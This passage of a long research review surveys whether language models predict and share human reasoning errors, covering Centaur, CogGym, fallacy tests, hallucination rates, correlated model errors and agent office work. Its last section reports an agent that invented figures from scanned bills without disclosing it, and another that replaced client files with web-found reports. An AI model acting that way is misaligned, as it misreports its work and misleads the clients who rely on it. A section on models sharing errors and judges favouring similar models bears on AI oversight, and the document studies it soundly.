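Post-training often increases the probability a model assigns to its top answer. That alone could produce a loss. In the example above, raising *q* from 80% to 99% makes the score much worse, even though the model's top answer still matches that of 80% of people.

Binz and colleagues tested whether post-training only made models more certain. In experiments with a fixed set of choices, they counted how often the answer each model rated most likely was the one the person gave. Greater certainty alone would not lower this share. It fell, so post-training must also change which answer the model rates most likely. Greater certainty may still explain part of the loss.

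The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's mental shortcuts and biases, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This is plausible, but the study measured how well the models predicted people, not how often the models were right. A model can become less like people either by no longer making their mistakes or by starting to make mistakes that people don't make.

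The gap has also grown in the Qwen family, where the average loss from instruction tuning rose from 0.02 for Qwen2 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. The base models kept getting better at predicting people over the same period, so changes in post-training are probably the cause. These figures cover only one developer, and other companies' models may have developed differently.

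### Describing the person barely helps

Researchers who want a model to stand in for a particular person often begin the prompt with a description of that person. Binz and colleagues used Psych-201 to test whether this works. Before each transcript, they put a short interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire answers, where these were available. The effect ranged from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.02, depending on the model. It was no larger in studies of child development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

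One possible reason is that the transcript already includes the person's earlier responses, which may reveal more about the next one than age or nationality does. A persona can convince judges in a Turing test by resembling some person, but to predict an individual, a model needs information about how that person differs from others of the same age and background.

### Centaur

Post-training can also make a model more like people if it rewards humanlike responses. Binz and colleagues made Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The researchers left the original model unchanged and trained a small set of added adjustable numbers, equal to 0.15% of its size. Training took about five days on one graphics processor and scored the model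 only on how well it predicted human responses.

Centaur predicted the behaviour of people it had not seen in training better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments compared. When Binz and colleagues tested it in 2026 on experiments from outside its training data, its average gain was 0.28 (standard error 0.10), about twice the size of the loss from training a model to reason.

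Centaur also shares at least one human weakness. In an earlier study, people could predict how other people would play simple economic games, but were bad at predicting artificial players whose choices had matching statistics. Centaur predicted the human players correctly 64% of the time and the artificial ones 35% of the time. If the inheritance claim is right, we would expect this from a system trained to imitate people.

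Critics doubt that Centaur simulates people in any stronger sense. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) distinguish between predicting a person's next choice and behaving like a person when running independently. For example, in a game with two slot machines, one pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap after 50 rounds. A good player will rarely change machines, so a program that always predicts the player's previous choice will usually be right. But if the program plays the game itself, it will never switch, even when the other machine pays out more often.

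Namazova and colleagues gave Centaur this game. It predicted a simulated learner's choices better than the original Llama did, but when it played alone, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed machines. They then gave it a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data, in which the sorting rule changes without warning. People sometimes keep using the old rule or lose track of the new one. Centaur, although trained on human choices, made both errors far more often than people did.

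The two groups disagree about another slot-machine task, in which exploring is more worthwhile when more rounds remain. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, playing alone, scored about as well as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that its choices did not change with the number of remaining rounds as people's do. The groups looked at different statistics, so Centaur could have matched people's overall score while playing differently.

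*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) replaced the instructions on four tasks with an order to always answer "J", which a person would presumably obey. Centaur's predictions then fitted the original participants' choices less well, but still better than the specialised psychological models did. The researchers conclude that Centaur relies partly on patterns in the responses, such as whether people tend to repeat a choice or alternate.

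Centaur also lacks some of the limits that cause human mistakes. University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes tests in which Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. According to a news story in *Science*, quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Human Mind in Software. It Is Alive!* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people manage about seven. Centaur can learn that people get the eighth digit of an account number wrong, even though it lacks the memory limit that causes the mistake.

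These objections apply mainly to the idea that Centaur is an emulation, a copy of the mechanism behind human behaviour. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Marcel Binz, who led the project, accepted part of this criticism when he told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur did not yet point to a new theory of the mind.

### CogGym, and whether accuracy makes models less human

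*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 language models on 258 experiments from 100 papers, mostly about common-sense judgement, such as how much someone is to blame for an accident or what a person's actions reveal about what they know. It found no sign that the most accurate models resemble people least, as one might expect if training for correct answers makes models less like people.

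The score for each experiment is the squared correlation between people's average answers and the model's. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The best model scored 0.59 on experiments presented as text, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human participants. Among models whose size is public, larger ones generally matched people's answers better.

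Wu and colleagues then considered whether the models fitted people poorly because the models were better at the tasks. Only 11 of the 258 experiments had published accuracy figures. In these, people were right 79% of the time on average and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini's answers tended to fit people's better in experiments where it was more accurate relative to them, with a correlation of 0.72.

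This is weak evidence about what happens when a model becomes better than people. It covers one model and about 4% of the experiments, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.19 to 0.93. Gemini was also slightly less accurate than people on average, so it mostly had not reached the range where higher accuracy would make it less like them.

Some of the differences were plainly errors by the models. In one experiment, people saw an object covered by a cloth and had to choose which of two uncovered objects it was. Of 29 participants, 97% correctly chose the bicycle. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the other object, a table, in all ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did so in nine. Wu and colleagues picked this as an extreme case, but it is clearly a machine-specific error.

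### How both findings can be true

The Psych-201 study compared each model before and after post-training. CogGym could not make this comparison because every model in it except Centaur was instruction-tuned. Newer and larger assistants can fit people better than older ones because their base models have improved, even if post-training removes part of the gain.

Greater accuracy can also make a model more or less like people, depending on where it starts. On the question that 80% of people answer correctly, a model that goes from 60% to 80% confidence in the right answer becomes more accurate and more like people. If it goes on to 99%, it becomes more accurate but less like them. On many of CogGym's tasks, Gemini may still have been in the range where greater accuracy makes a model more like people.

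The two studies also measured different things. CogGym's main score compares average answers, so a model can do well on it even if its answers vary much less than people's. When Wu and colleagues asked models the same question repeatedly, GPT-5.2's answers showed 72% of the variability found among people, Gemini's 38% and Claude Opus's 10%. The Psych-201 measure penalises this lack of variety because it scores the model on every individual response, including unusual ones.

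The difference between the measures may also help explain Centaur's mediocre score on CogGym. It scored 0.42 on text, while an instruction-tuned version of the Llama model it is based on scored 0.48. Each score has a standard error of 0.03, so the gap is not large, but Centaur's advantage does not extend to every new task.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that post-training helps models predict people in some situations and hurts in others. They compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money or deciding whether to trust a seller. The base model predicted people better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained model in 22. Telling the models to act as a naive, selfish or emotional player did not close the gap.

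The result was reversed in games with a single round, where post-trained models won about four times as many comparisons as base models. They won about twice as many when people chose between simple lotteries, and were also better at predicting the first round of the longer games. In the one-round games, their predictions were closer than those of base models to the textbook solution, in which no player could gain by changing only their own choice. People's choices were also fairly close to that solution.

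Over several rounds, people begin to return favours, take revenge and act on what they have learned about the other player. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts a model's predictions towards how people ought to behave. This shift improves predictions when people behave roughly as they ought to and worsens them otherwise. It would also fit the large losses on reasoning in Psych-201, where many experiments study people's departures from correct reasoning.

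### Predicting a mistake without being prone to it

These studies measure how well a model predicts people, but a good predictor need not share their limitations. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), before most of the evidence existed. He pointed out that predicting text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The writer picks 9,967 and 9,973 and multiplies them to get 99,400,891. A model is given the product first and has to factor it to predict what follows. With much larger primes, multiplying them would still be easy, but no known method could factor the product in a reasonable time.

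Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to mistakes. An actress who knows you well enough to predict your errors could play you on stage and make those errors at the right moments, without being as error-prone as you are. Yudkowsky concluded that the task developers train language models to do is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models ended up thinking as people do. If that is right, a model can reproduce human errors in its text without being limited by them, as Maia-2 does when it plays chess like a beginner.

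Research on reading gives this argument some support. People read more slowly when a word is unexpected, so psychologists use a language model's probability for each word to estimate how much it will surprise a reader. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reports that these estimates first improved as models became better at predicting text, then got worse. Since about 2022, the leading models have predicted words much better than readers can. For example, a model is likely to expect "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", while many readers don't know where he was born. A child has encountered at most about 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion.

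This is consistent with the finding that base models keep getting better at predicting people in Psych-201. The reading studies use the model's own predictions in place of the reader's, while Psych-201 tests whether the model can predict what somebody else will do. A model that learns more facts will assign "Tupelo" a higher probability than a reader would, and it may also get better at predicting which quiz questions the reader will miss.

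CogGym contains a similar contrast. Wu and colleagues collected repeated answers from the models and also asked them to estimate how a group of people would answer. They scored both against the human answers on a scale from 0, a perfect match, to 1, the greatest possible mismatch. In text experiments, Gemini's median score was 0.29 for its repeated answers and 0.11 for its estimates. So it described the variety in people's answers much better than it reproduced it when answering repeatedly.

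In the replies to Yudkowsky's post, one reviewer objected that its argument doesn't fully support its title. The training task is prediction, but that doesn't establish how the trained model works inside. The same reviewer denied that the task is harder than being human, since people's own goals also leave room for unlimited improvement. Others defended a narrower claim, that the training task keeps rewarding further ability after a model reaches the human level, and Yudkowsky confirmed that this was what he meant. That claim refutes the idea that a model trained on human text can never surpass people, but it doesn't show that any particular model has. Another reviewer thought the question was becoming less important because developers now train models on much more than predicting human text.

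The actress also has enough time and ability to work out both the right answer and the mistake, and a real model may not. A model has limited computing power, and the way to predict a common mistake with the least computation is often to use the same shortcut that leads people to it. If most writers judge a risk by how easily they can recall an example, a model that does something similar will predict their judgements well. Individual slips don't come from such a shared shortcut, so a model is most likely to adopt the errors that many people share into its own reasoning.

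## Reasoning mistakes that language models share with people, and those they do not

If language models learn the errors that many people share, they should give the same wrong answers as people to the same questions. Researchers have looked for this overlap in everyday reasoning, logic puzzles and popular myths. They have found considerable overlap, but also many mistakes that models share mainly with one another.

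### Soup on the table

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short problems about everyday events, each with two possible answers. In one problem, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. It gets colder, because it isn't on the stove, but people and models often chose "warmer". Both did well when the soup was on the stove. People also did well when they were told that the soup got colder and asked where it was.

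Details that should make no difference had large effects. When the table held coffee, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% answered correctly when the table held stew.

People answered 71% of the problems correctly. Gemma-4-12b, a small Google model whose answers matched people's best, answered 61% correctly. Studdiford and Lupyan sorted the problems into 22 groups by topic and question type, and the correlation between Gemma's results and people's across these groups was 0.89. The match was looser for individual problems, with a correlation of 0.40 in a set where only irrelevant details changed, such as coffee instead of stew.

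Carelessness doesn't explain most of the human errors. When the researchers tested a second group and later repeated the questions each person had got wrong, people tended to get them wrong again and gave reasons for their answers. Some may have been following the conventions of storytelling, in which a stove that is mentioned usually heats something. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the problems are somewhat ambiguous. But this ambiguity can't easily explain why coffee and stew gave such different results.

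Stronger models did better than people on the same problems. DeepSeek-R1 answered 90% of them correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 87%. Their answers matched people's less closely because the models avoided mistakes that people often made.

### Fallacies that a theory predicts

Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. You then learn that Sally has a king. In one experiment, about 60% of people said it follows that Mary has an ace. It doesn't, because Sally could have a king while John has a queen and someone else has a jack.

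According to the Erotetic Theory of Reasoning, people make this mistake because they treat the first statement as a question with two possible answers and the second as a hint about which is right. The king appears only in the first answer, so they drop the other too early.

In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), Richardson, Kearns and colleagues used a software version of the theory to generate 383 problems for which it predicts a fallacy. They turned the problems into stories, such as one about an alchemist studying strange substances, and asked 38 models what, if anything, followed. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, which is based on users' votes for the better of two models' answers.

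More capable models were no more likely to be right, and the average model gave a logically correct answer 40.6% of the time. But the predicted fallacies made up a larger share of the more capable models' errors (the rank correlation between capability and this share was 0.36). For example, if two models each got 60 problems wrong, and 15 of the weaker model's errors were predicted fallacies compared with 24 of the stronger model's, the stronger model's errors would be more like people's even though it was no more accurate.

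The trend is modest, and the total number of fallacies did not clearly rise with ability. The researchers compared the models' answers with the theory's predictions, not with people's answers to the same 383 problems. The newest models tested date from early 2025, and the researchers limited how long the models could reason. One model still got 91.7% of the problems right, so language models can avoid these fallacies.

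The order of the statements affected the models' answers, as it does people's, even though it makes no logical difference. Reversing it turned 68% of GPT-4.5's fallacies and half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's into correct answers. Some of these answers might also have changed if the researchers had asked again in the original order.

### Popular misconceptions

TruthfulQA, a test that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021, was an early demonstration that models repeat what people wrongly believe. It has 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a myth or misconception. The best model at the time answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues list repeating common falsehoods as a separate kind of error from making up facts or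 sources.

TruthfulQA is now a poor guide to how often leading models repeat misconceptions. Its questions and answers have been public for five years, so a model may have learned them in training. Famous myths are also the ones that writers most often debunk. A model could do well on the test and still repeat a misconception that hardly anyone has corrected in writing, such as a mistaken belief common in one profession.

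### The rules behind wrong answers

Counting shared mistakes doesn't show how people and models arrived at them. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the rule behind each wrong answer. They used puzzles from ARC, a test in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

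In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. Many people instead coloured the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

The researchers began with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly. They asked a language model to change a few lines so that the program would draw the same wrong grid as a particular person or AI, then ran each altered program and kept only those that did. Each program they kept is a reasonable guess at the rule that person or AI followed, though other rules could produce the same grid. The method found programs for about half of the human errors and about half or more of the machine errors.

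These programs suggest that people and models go wrong in broadly similar ways. Both tend to use rules that are too simple or that fit only some of the examples. The most common error in both is to base a decision on the wrong feature, such as a shape's position when the rule depends on how common the shape is.

LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors by the operations in the programs. The table's last column gives the chance that a classifier correctly picks the machine error when shown one human and one machine error on the same puzzle. Guessing would give 50%. The ranges cover three types of classifier.

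| Solver | Puzzles solved | Errors from using the wrong feature | Machine error identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 45% | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 64% | 58–61% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 62% | 57–63% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 49% | 68–77% for medium and low |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 43% | 68–77% for medium and low |

The classifiers did not do reliably better than chance on the two systems that beat people. When the errors of all four systems were combined, the classifiers were right 65% to 69% of the time. The clues were small. Machine errors more often involved unnecessary arithmetic, such as doubling a number, while human errors more often involved leaving out a step of drawing or colouring.

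However, people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. The rank correlation between people's success rates and each system's ranged from 0.30 to 0.34. The correlations between systems were higher, at 0.49 to 0.82, although three of the four systems were the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

Other tests have found similarly weak agreement between models and people about what is hard. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the words models missed in the New York Times Spelling Bee with those people missed, and found correlations of 0.28 to 0.42. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) asked models to predict which exam questions students would find difficult. The models' predictions matched one another more closely than they matched the students' actual difficulties, and advanced models overestimated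 the students.

These results help reconcile the studies of soup and of fallacies. As models improve, they make fewer of the mistakes that people make, so their answers match people's less well overall. The mistakes they still make can be the kinds people make, even if they make them on different problems than people do.

The ARC study probably overstates the similarity between human and model errors. The researchers removed wrong answers that differed from the correct grid by only one or two squares, because many of these looked like misclicks. That makes sense in a study of reasoning, but misclicks are a typical human error that a model can't make without a mouse. The comparison also leaves out all the errors for which no program was found, and these may be the strangest.

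### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Like people, language models can respond to a question they can't answer with "I don't know" or with a confident guess, and the leading models differ greatly in how often they do each.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. A model gains points for correct answers, loses points for wrong ones and gets zero for declining to answer. If a right answer is worth one point and a wrong one costs one point, then a guess that has probability *p* of being right earns on average

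$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

so guessing pays only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. On an ordinary exam with no penalty, the average gain is *p*, and guessing always pays. A model that developers train or choose by its marks on ordinary exams may therefore learn to guess.

Artificial Analysis defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the share of questions it answers wrongly out of all those it does not answer correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported at the test's launch that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. The current version no longer includes questions that most models could answer. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, answering 79% of the questions correctly at its maximum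 effort. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it must answer about 12% of the questions wrongly, which gives it a hallucination rate of about 57%.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions. The first gives wrong answers to 57% of the other 300, or 171, while the second gives wrong answers to 4%, or 12. A user who can't check the answers would be much better off with the second model, even though both know the same number of answers.

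A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows a lot. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, far below Claude Fable 5.2's.

People bluff too, but the test compares models only with one another, so it can't show whether any of them guesses about as often as a person would. The results do count against a simple version of the inheritance claim, in which guessing comes straight from human writing. All of these models learned from huge amounts of that writing, so their rates should be much closer together if the claim were true. Developers' choices in post-training are a more likely cause of the difference.

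### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that vary

Asking a model the same question many times shows whether it keeps making the same mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this to divide models' errors into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. For a numerical answer *a* with true value *t* and average answer $\bar a$, the division is

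$$\mathbb{E}[(a-t)^2] = (\bar a - t)^2 + \mathbb{E}[(a-\bar a)^2]$$

The left side is the average squared error. The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance.

Suppose the correct total of an invoice is $100, and three models each add it up many times. The first always answers $110. The second answers $90 half the time and $110 the other half. The third answers $102 half the time and $118 the other half.

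| Model's answers | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Share due to variance | Total after averaging four answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| $90 or $110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 25 |
| $102 or $118 | 100 | 64 | 164 | 39% | 116 |

The first two models have the same total error, but averaging helps only the second. The last column is calculated assuming that the attempts are independent, so averaging four of them divides the variance by four.

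Hägele and colleagues put each question to a model at least 30 times. They used programming tasks and multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge. For the multiple-choice questions, they adapted the formula to probabilities. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of the errors that remained, so the larger models failed more consistently. On the hardest questions, its share stayed the same or grew, which means that consistent errors fell at least as fast as inconsistent ones, though this trend was noisy.

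Variance also made up more of the error when models reasoned for longer, partly because hard questions take more reasoning. But when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the longer ones were much less consistent than the shorter ones, although about equally accurate. Asking for more reasoning instead made most models' errors slightly more consistent. So long reasoning may not itself cause the inconsistency, and an attempt may run long because the reasoning has strayed from the problem.

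Averaging o4-mini's answers reduced their variance as the theory predicts but did not change their bias. An employer can average a model's answers to a calculation in the same way, but not an action that can't be undone, such as sending a payment.

People and models both make errors from bias and from variance, so neither kind of error is especially human. A mistake that a model repeats every time may be one that most people make, such as expecting the stew to get warmer, or one that few people would make, such as KataGo's failure to protect its rings of stones. Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows whether bias or variance is larger, but only a comparison with people can show whether they make the same mistake.

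### Mistakes that models share with each other

Firms that use one model to check another need to know whether the two make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

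Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Errors in the tests' official answers may explain part of this. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models will both give the true answer, and the researchers will count it as a shared mistake. Such questions make up a larger share of a model's apparent errors as it improves, but they could not easily explain the agreement between weaker models.

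Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared more than 100 models with public weights. They used a stricter version of error consistency that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. They found that models from different developers made more similar mistakes as their capabilities increased.

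When Goel and colleagues used models to mark answers without an answer key, the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

Two studies from 2026 report even closer agreement. In one of them, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Shared errors are one reason the vote did worse, but weaker models outvoting a better one would also lower the vote's score.

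*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, whereas a typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The human figure comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough. Some correlation is unavoidable, because two careful forecasters who both give an event a 70% chance make the same error if it doesn't happen, even without copying each other.

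Shared errors matter even if nobody uses one model to check another. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers' rankings had been unrelated, only about 0.3% ($0.75^{20}$) would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants really were a poor fit for the job, so not all of these rejections were errors. But when models share errors, an applicant whom one model underrates is more likely to be underrated by the others too.

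### Three explanations of a human-like error

A model may make the same mistake as people because it copied the mistake from text, because it uses a similar shortcut, or because the problem would lead almost any solver to that mistake. The way to get rid of the mistake depends on which of these is the cause.

It is easiest to check whether the problem forces the error. A simple logic program given the same information solves the card puzzle correctly, so the problem doesn't force anyone to conclude that Mary has an ace. But on ARC, LeGris and colleagues found that 1.7% of the human errors they could reproduce followed a rule that fits every example but gives a different answer from the official one. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figure was 6.7%. The examples alone can't show that such a rule is wrong, so using it was arguably not a mistake.

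Copying is the natural explanation when a model repeats a popular myth, since the false statement is in its training data. Copying may also explain some biases in judgement. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested models for 32 such biases, including anchoring, in which a number mentioned in the question pulls the answer towards it. They finetuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on the instruction data that developers had used to turn the other into an assistant. The pattern of biases depended mostly on the base model rather than the instruction data.

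This fits the idea that models pick up biases from the text they are first trained on. But the two base models also differ in design, and a network could develop its own shortcuts while learning to predict that text. The experiment shows when most of the biases arise, but the models could have either copied them from the text or developed them through a mechanism similar to the one in people.

Copying common phrases can't fully explain the soup problem. Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for how often the words in each problem occur together, and for how improbable the words were according to an older, smaller language model. The models' answers still helped predict which problems people would get wrong. But a model could have learned a more general pattern from text, such as that stoves in stories usually heat the food.

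Studdiford and Lupyan looked for a similar mechanism in Gemma's attention heads, the components that pass information between the words of a text. Some heads responded mainly to details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as whether Ali is standing near a painting or a mountain. Others responded to relations that should, such as north or south. Switching off the first kind quickly made the model's answers less like people's, while switching off the second kind had less effect than switching off heads at random. They found the same pattern across 15 models.

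The researchers conclude that models resemble people on these problems because they match patterns. The experiment is good evidence about the models, but switching off the detail-sensitive heads also made them less accurate, so some of the lost resemblance may come from general damage. The researchers couldn't run the same experiment on people, so the claim that people match patterns in the same way is an inference from their similar mistakes.

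The ARC results suggest that limited effort may also play a part. When GPT-OSS-120B had less room to reason, its wrong rules became simpler and fitted fewer of the examples. People may likewise settle on the first rule that seems good enough.

The explanations can also be true together, when a network learns people's shortcut by being trained to predict what they write. This probably happened with the soup, while copying alone can explain most myths.

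### An experiment to tell them apart

The cleanest test would be to train the same model from scratch on different texts, give every version the same post-training, and see which mistakes remain. Itzhak and colleagues considered such a test but called it "costly and unrealistic". It would be affordable with very small models and artificial text, like those Abreu and colleagues used to study how models can outperform the experts they learn from.

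For the card fallacy, researchers could write a program that generates millions of short stories in which characters reason about statements of the form "either A and B, or C and D". In one version, the characters would commit the fallacy as often as people do. In another, they would always reason correctly. In a third, they would make a mistake that people don't make, such as always choosing the alternative that the hint does not mention. Researchers would then train a separate model on each version and give all three models the same new problems.

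| Explanation | Stories with the human fallacy | Stories with correct reasoning | Stories with the invented mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from text | Human fallacy | Few errors | Invented mistake |
| Forced by the problem | Human fallacy | Human fallacy | Human fallacy |
| Similar mechanism | Human fallacy | Human fallacy, mainly on harder problems | A mixture of both mistakes |

The last two rows predict similar results, so the experiment also needs a logic program that receives the same information as the networks. If the program also makes the mistake, the problem itself forces it. If only the networks make it, the cause is how they reason. Researchers could then shrink the network or limit its reasoning, and put people under time pressure. If people and models rely on similar shortcuts because their resources are limited, the mistake should become more common in both, and on the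 same problems.

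## Office work: how AI agents and people do the same tasks

Office tasks take many steps, and a screen recording captures most of them, whereas a wrong answer to a test question reveals little about how someone reached it. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 professionals and four AI agents doing the same 16 tasks. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it open files, run programs and click buttons.

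The researchers used a US government database of occupations to decide which kinds of work to test. They found 287 occupations that rely on computers, and five kinds of work that make up 71.9% of what people in those occupations do each day: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They took most of the tasks from an existing test of AI agents, set in a simulated software company, and wrote the others themselves. The tasks included matching invoices and writing a job description. The researchers left out communication and decision-making.

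Three freelancers with relevant experience did each task, using any software they liked. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, a commercial agent called Manus, and the open-source OpenHands, which ran once with GPT-4o and once with Claude Sonnet 4.

### From clicks to comparable steps

The average recording of a person held 5,831 clicks, keystrokes and other actions, or 981 after software merged repeated ones. The average agent took only 34, partly because it could write an entire file in one action. To make the recordings comparable, the researchers turned them into workflows:

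1. Software split each recording wherever the screen changed sharply, for example from a web browser to a code editor.
2. A language model joined neighbouring pieces that belonged together and named the goal of each step. Widening columns and putting a header in bold became "apply formatting to data sheet".
3. A language model matched steps between two workers, and the researchers corrected the matches by hand.

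People and agents shared 83.0% of their steps, compared with 83.5% for two people. Of the steps matched between people and agents, 99.8% came in the same order. The overlap in steps falls to 74.6% when all pairs of a person and an agent are counted, including agents that got stuck partway.

Similar steps are weak evidence that the agents were simulating people, because anyone who has to analyse data and present the results will open the files first and make the slides last. The step names can also hide differences. When an agent made up the contents of five receipts, the software still labelled the step as extracting data from them, so an invented result could count as a match with honest work.

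The differences were larger when the researchers divided the steps into smaller ones. Agents then matched 34.9% of the steps of people who wrote programs, but only 7.1% of the steps of those who didn't.

### Designing a web page by eye and in code

One task was to design a company's landing page, the first page a visitor sees. People tended to work by eye in graphical programs such as Figma, where they browsed other designers' templates and moved elements around.

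Across all the tasks, agents wrote programs in 93.8% of their attempts. OpenHands with Claude wrote the page in HTML, the standard language for web pages. OpenHands with GPT-4o drew a picture of a page using a basic Python drawing tool. ChatGPT Agent used an image generator, and Manus used a program that its developers had built. On one design task, ChatGPT Agent tried Figma, spent many steps working out how to use it, and went back to writing programs.

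Two of the three people made landing pages that worked on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while all the agents made pages for laptops only. The instructions hadn't asked for phone and tablet support, but experienced designers know that clients usually expect it.

The table shows how many steps people and agents had in common and how well they did. Automatic checks at several points in each task gave partial credit.

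| Kind of work | Steps shared | People's score | Agents' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 84.5% | 82.3% | 52.1% |
| Engineering | 90.0% | 91.7% | 25.0% |
| Computation | 88.0% | 71.5% | 49.3% |
| Writing | 80.3% | 94.4% | 64.6% |
| Design | 72.1% | 91.7% | 60.6% |

Agents shared the most steps with people in engineering, but scored lowest there. They went through the right stages but often couldn't get the software running, and ChatGPT Agent had trouble reaching the test websites. In design, the overlap in steps was not statistically distinguishable from the 50% that the researchers treated as chance, yet agents did better there than in most other kinds of work. Five kinds of work are too few to show much of a pattern, but there is no sign here that agents succeeded because they worked like people.

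### The price of checking

On tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time than people. People charged an average of $24.79 per task. OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude, or 96.2% and 90.4% less.

These savings leave out the cost of finding and fixing bad work. OpenHands with Claude scored 50.3%. Suppose for simplicity that it does half its tasks correctly and that a person checks every result, at a cost of *c* dollars, and redoes the failures at the usual price. The average cost of a task is then

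$$2.39 + c + 0.5 \times 24.79 \approx 14.79 + c$$

The agent saves money only if a check costs less than about $10 (40% of the price of having a person do the task).

Freelancers who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who handed an entire task to AI were 17.7% slower. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to checking and debugging, though these freelancers may also have been less skilled.

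### Invented numbers and substituted files

One task required workers to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. An agent failed to extract the figures, made up plausible ones and delivered the spreadsheet. It didn't mention this, even in its written reasoning. In another task, the client supplied companies' annual financial reports. An agent had trouble extracting numbers from them, so it searched the web and used reports it found there. That may have done no harm, because such reports are public, but doing the same could ruin work that depends on a client's private files.

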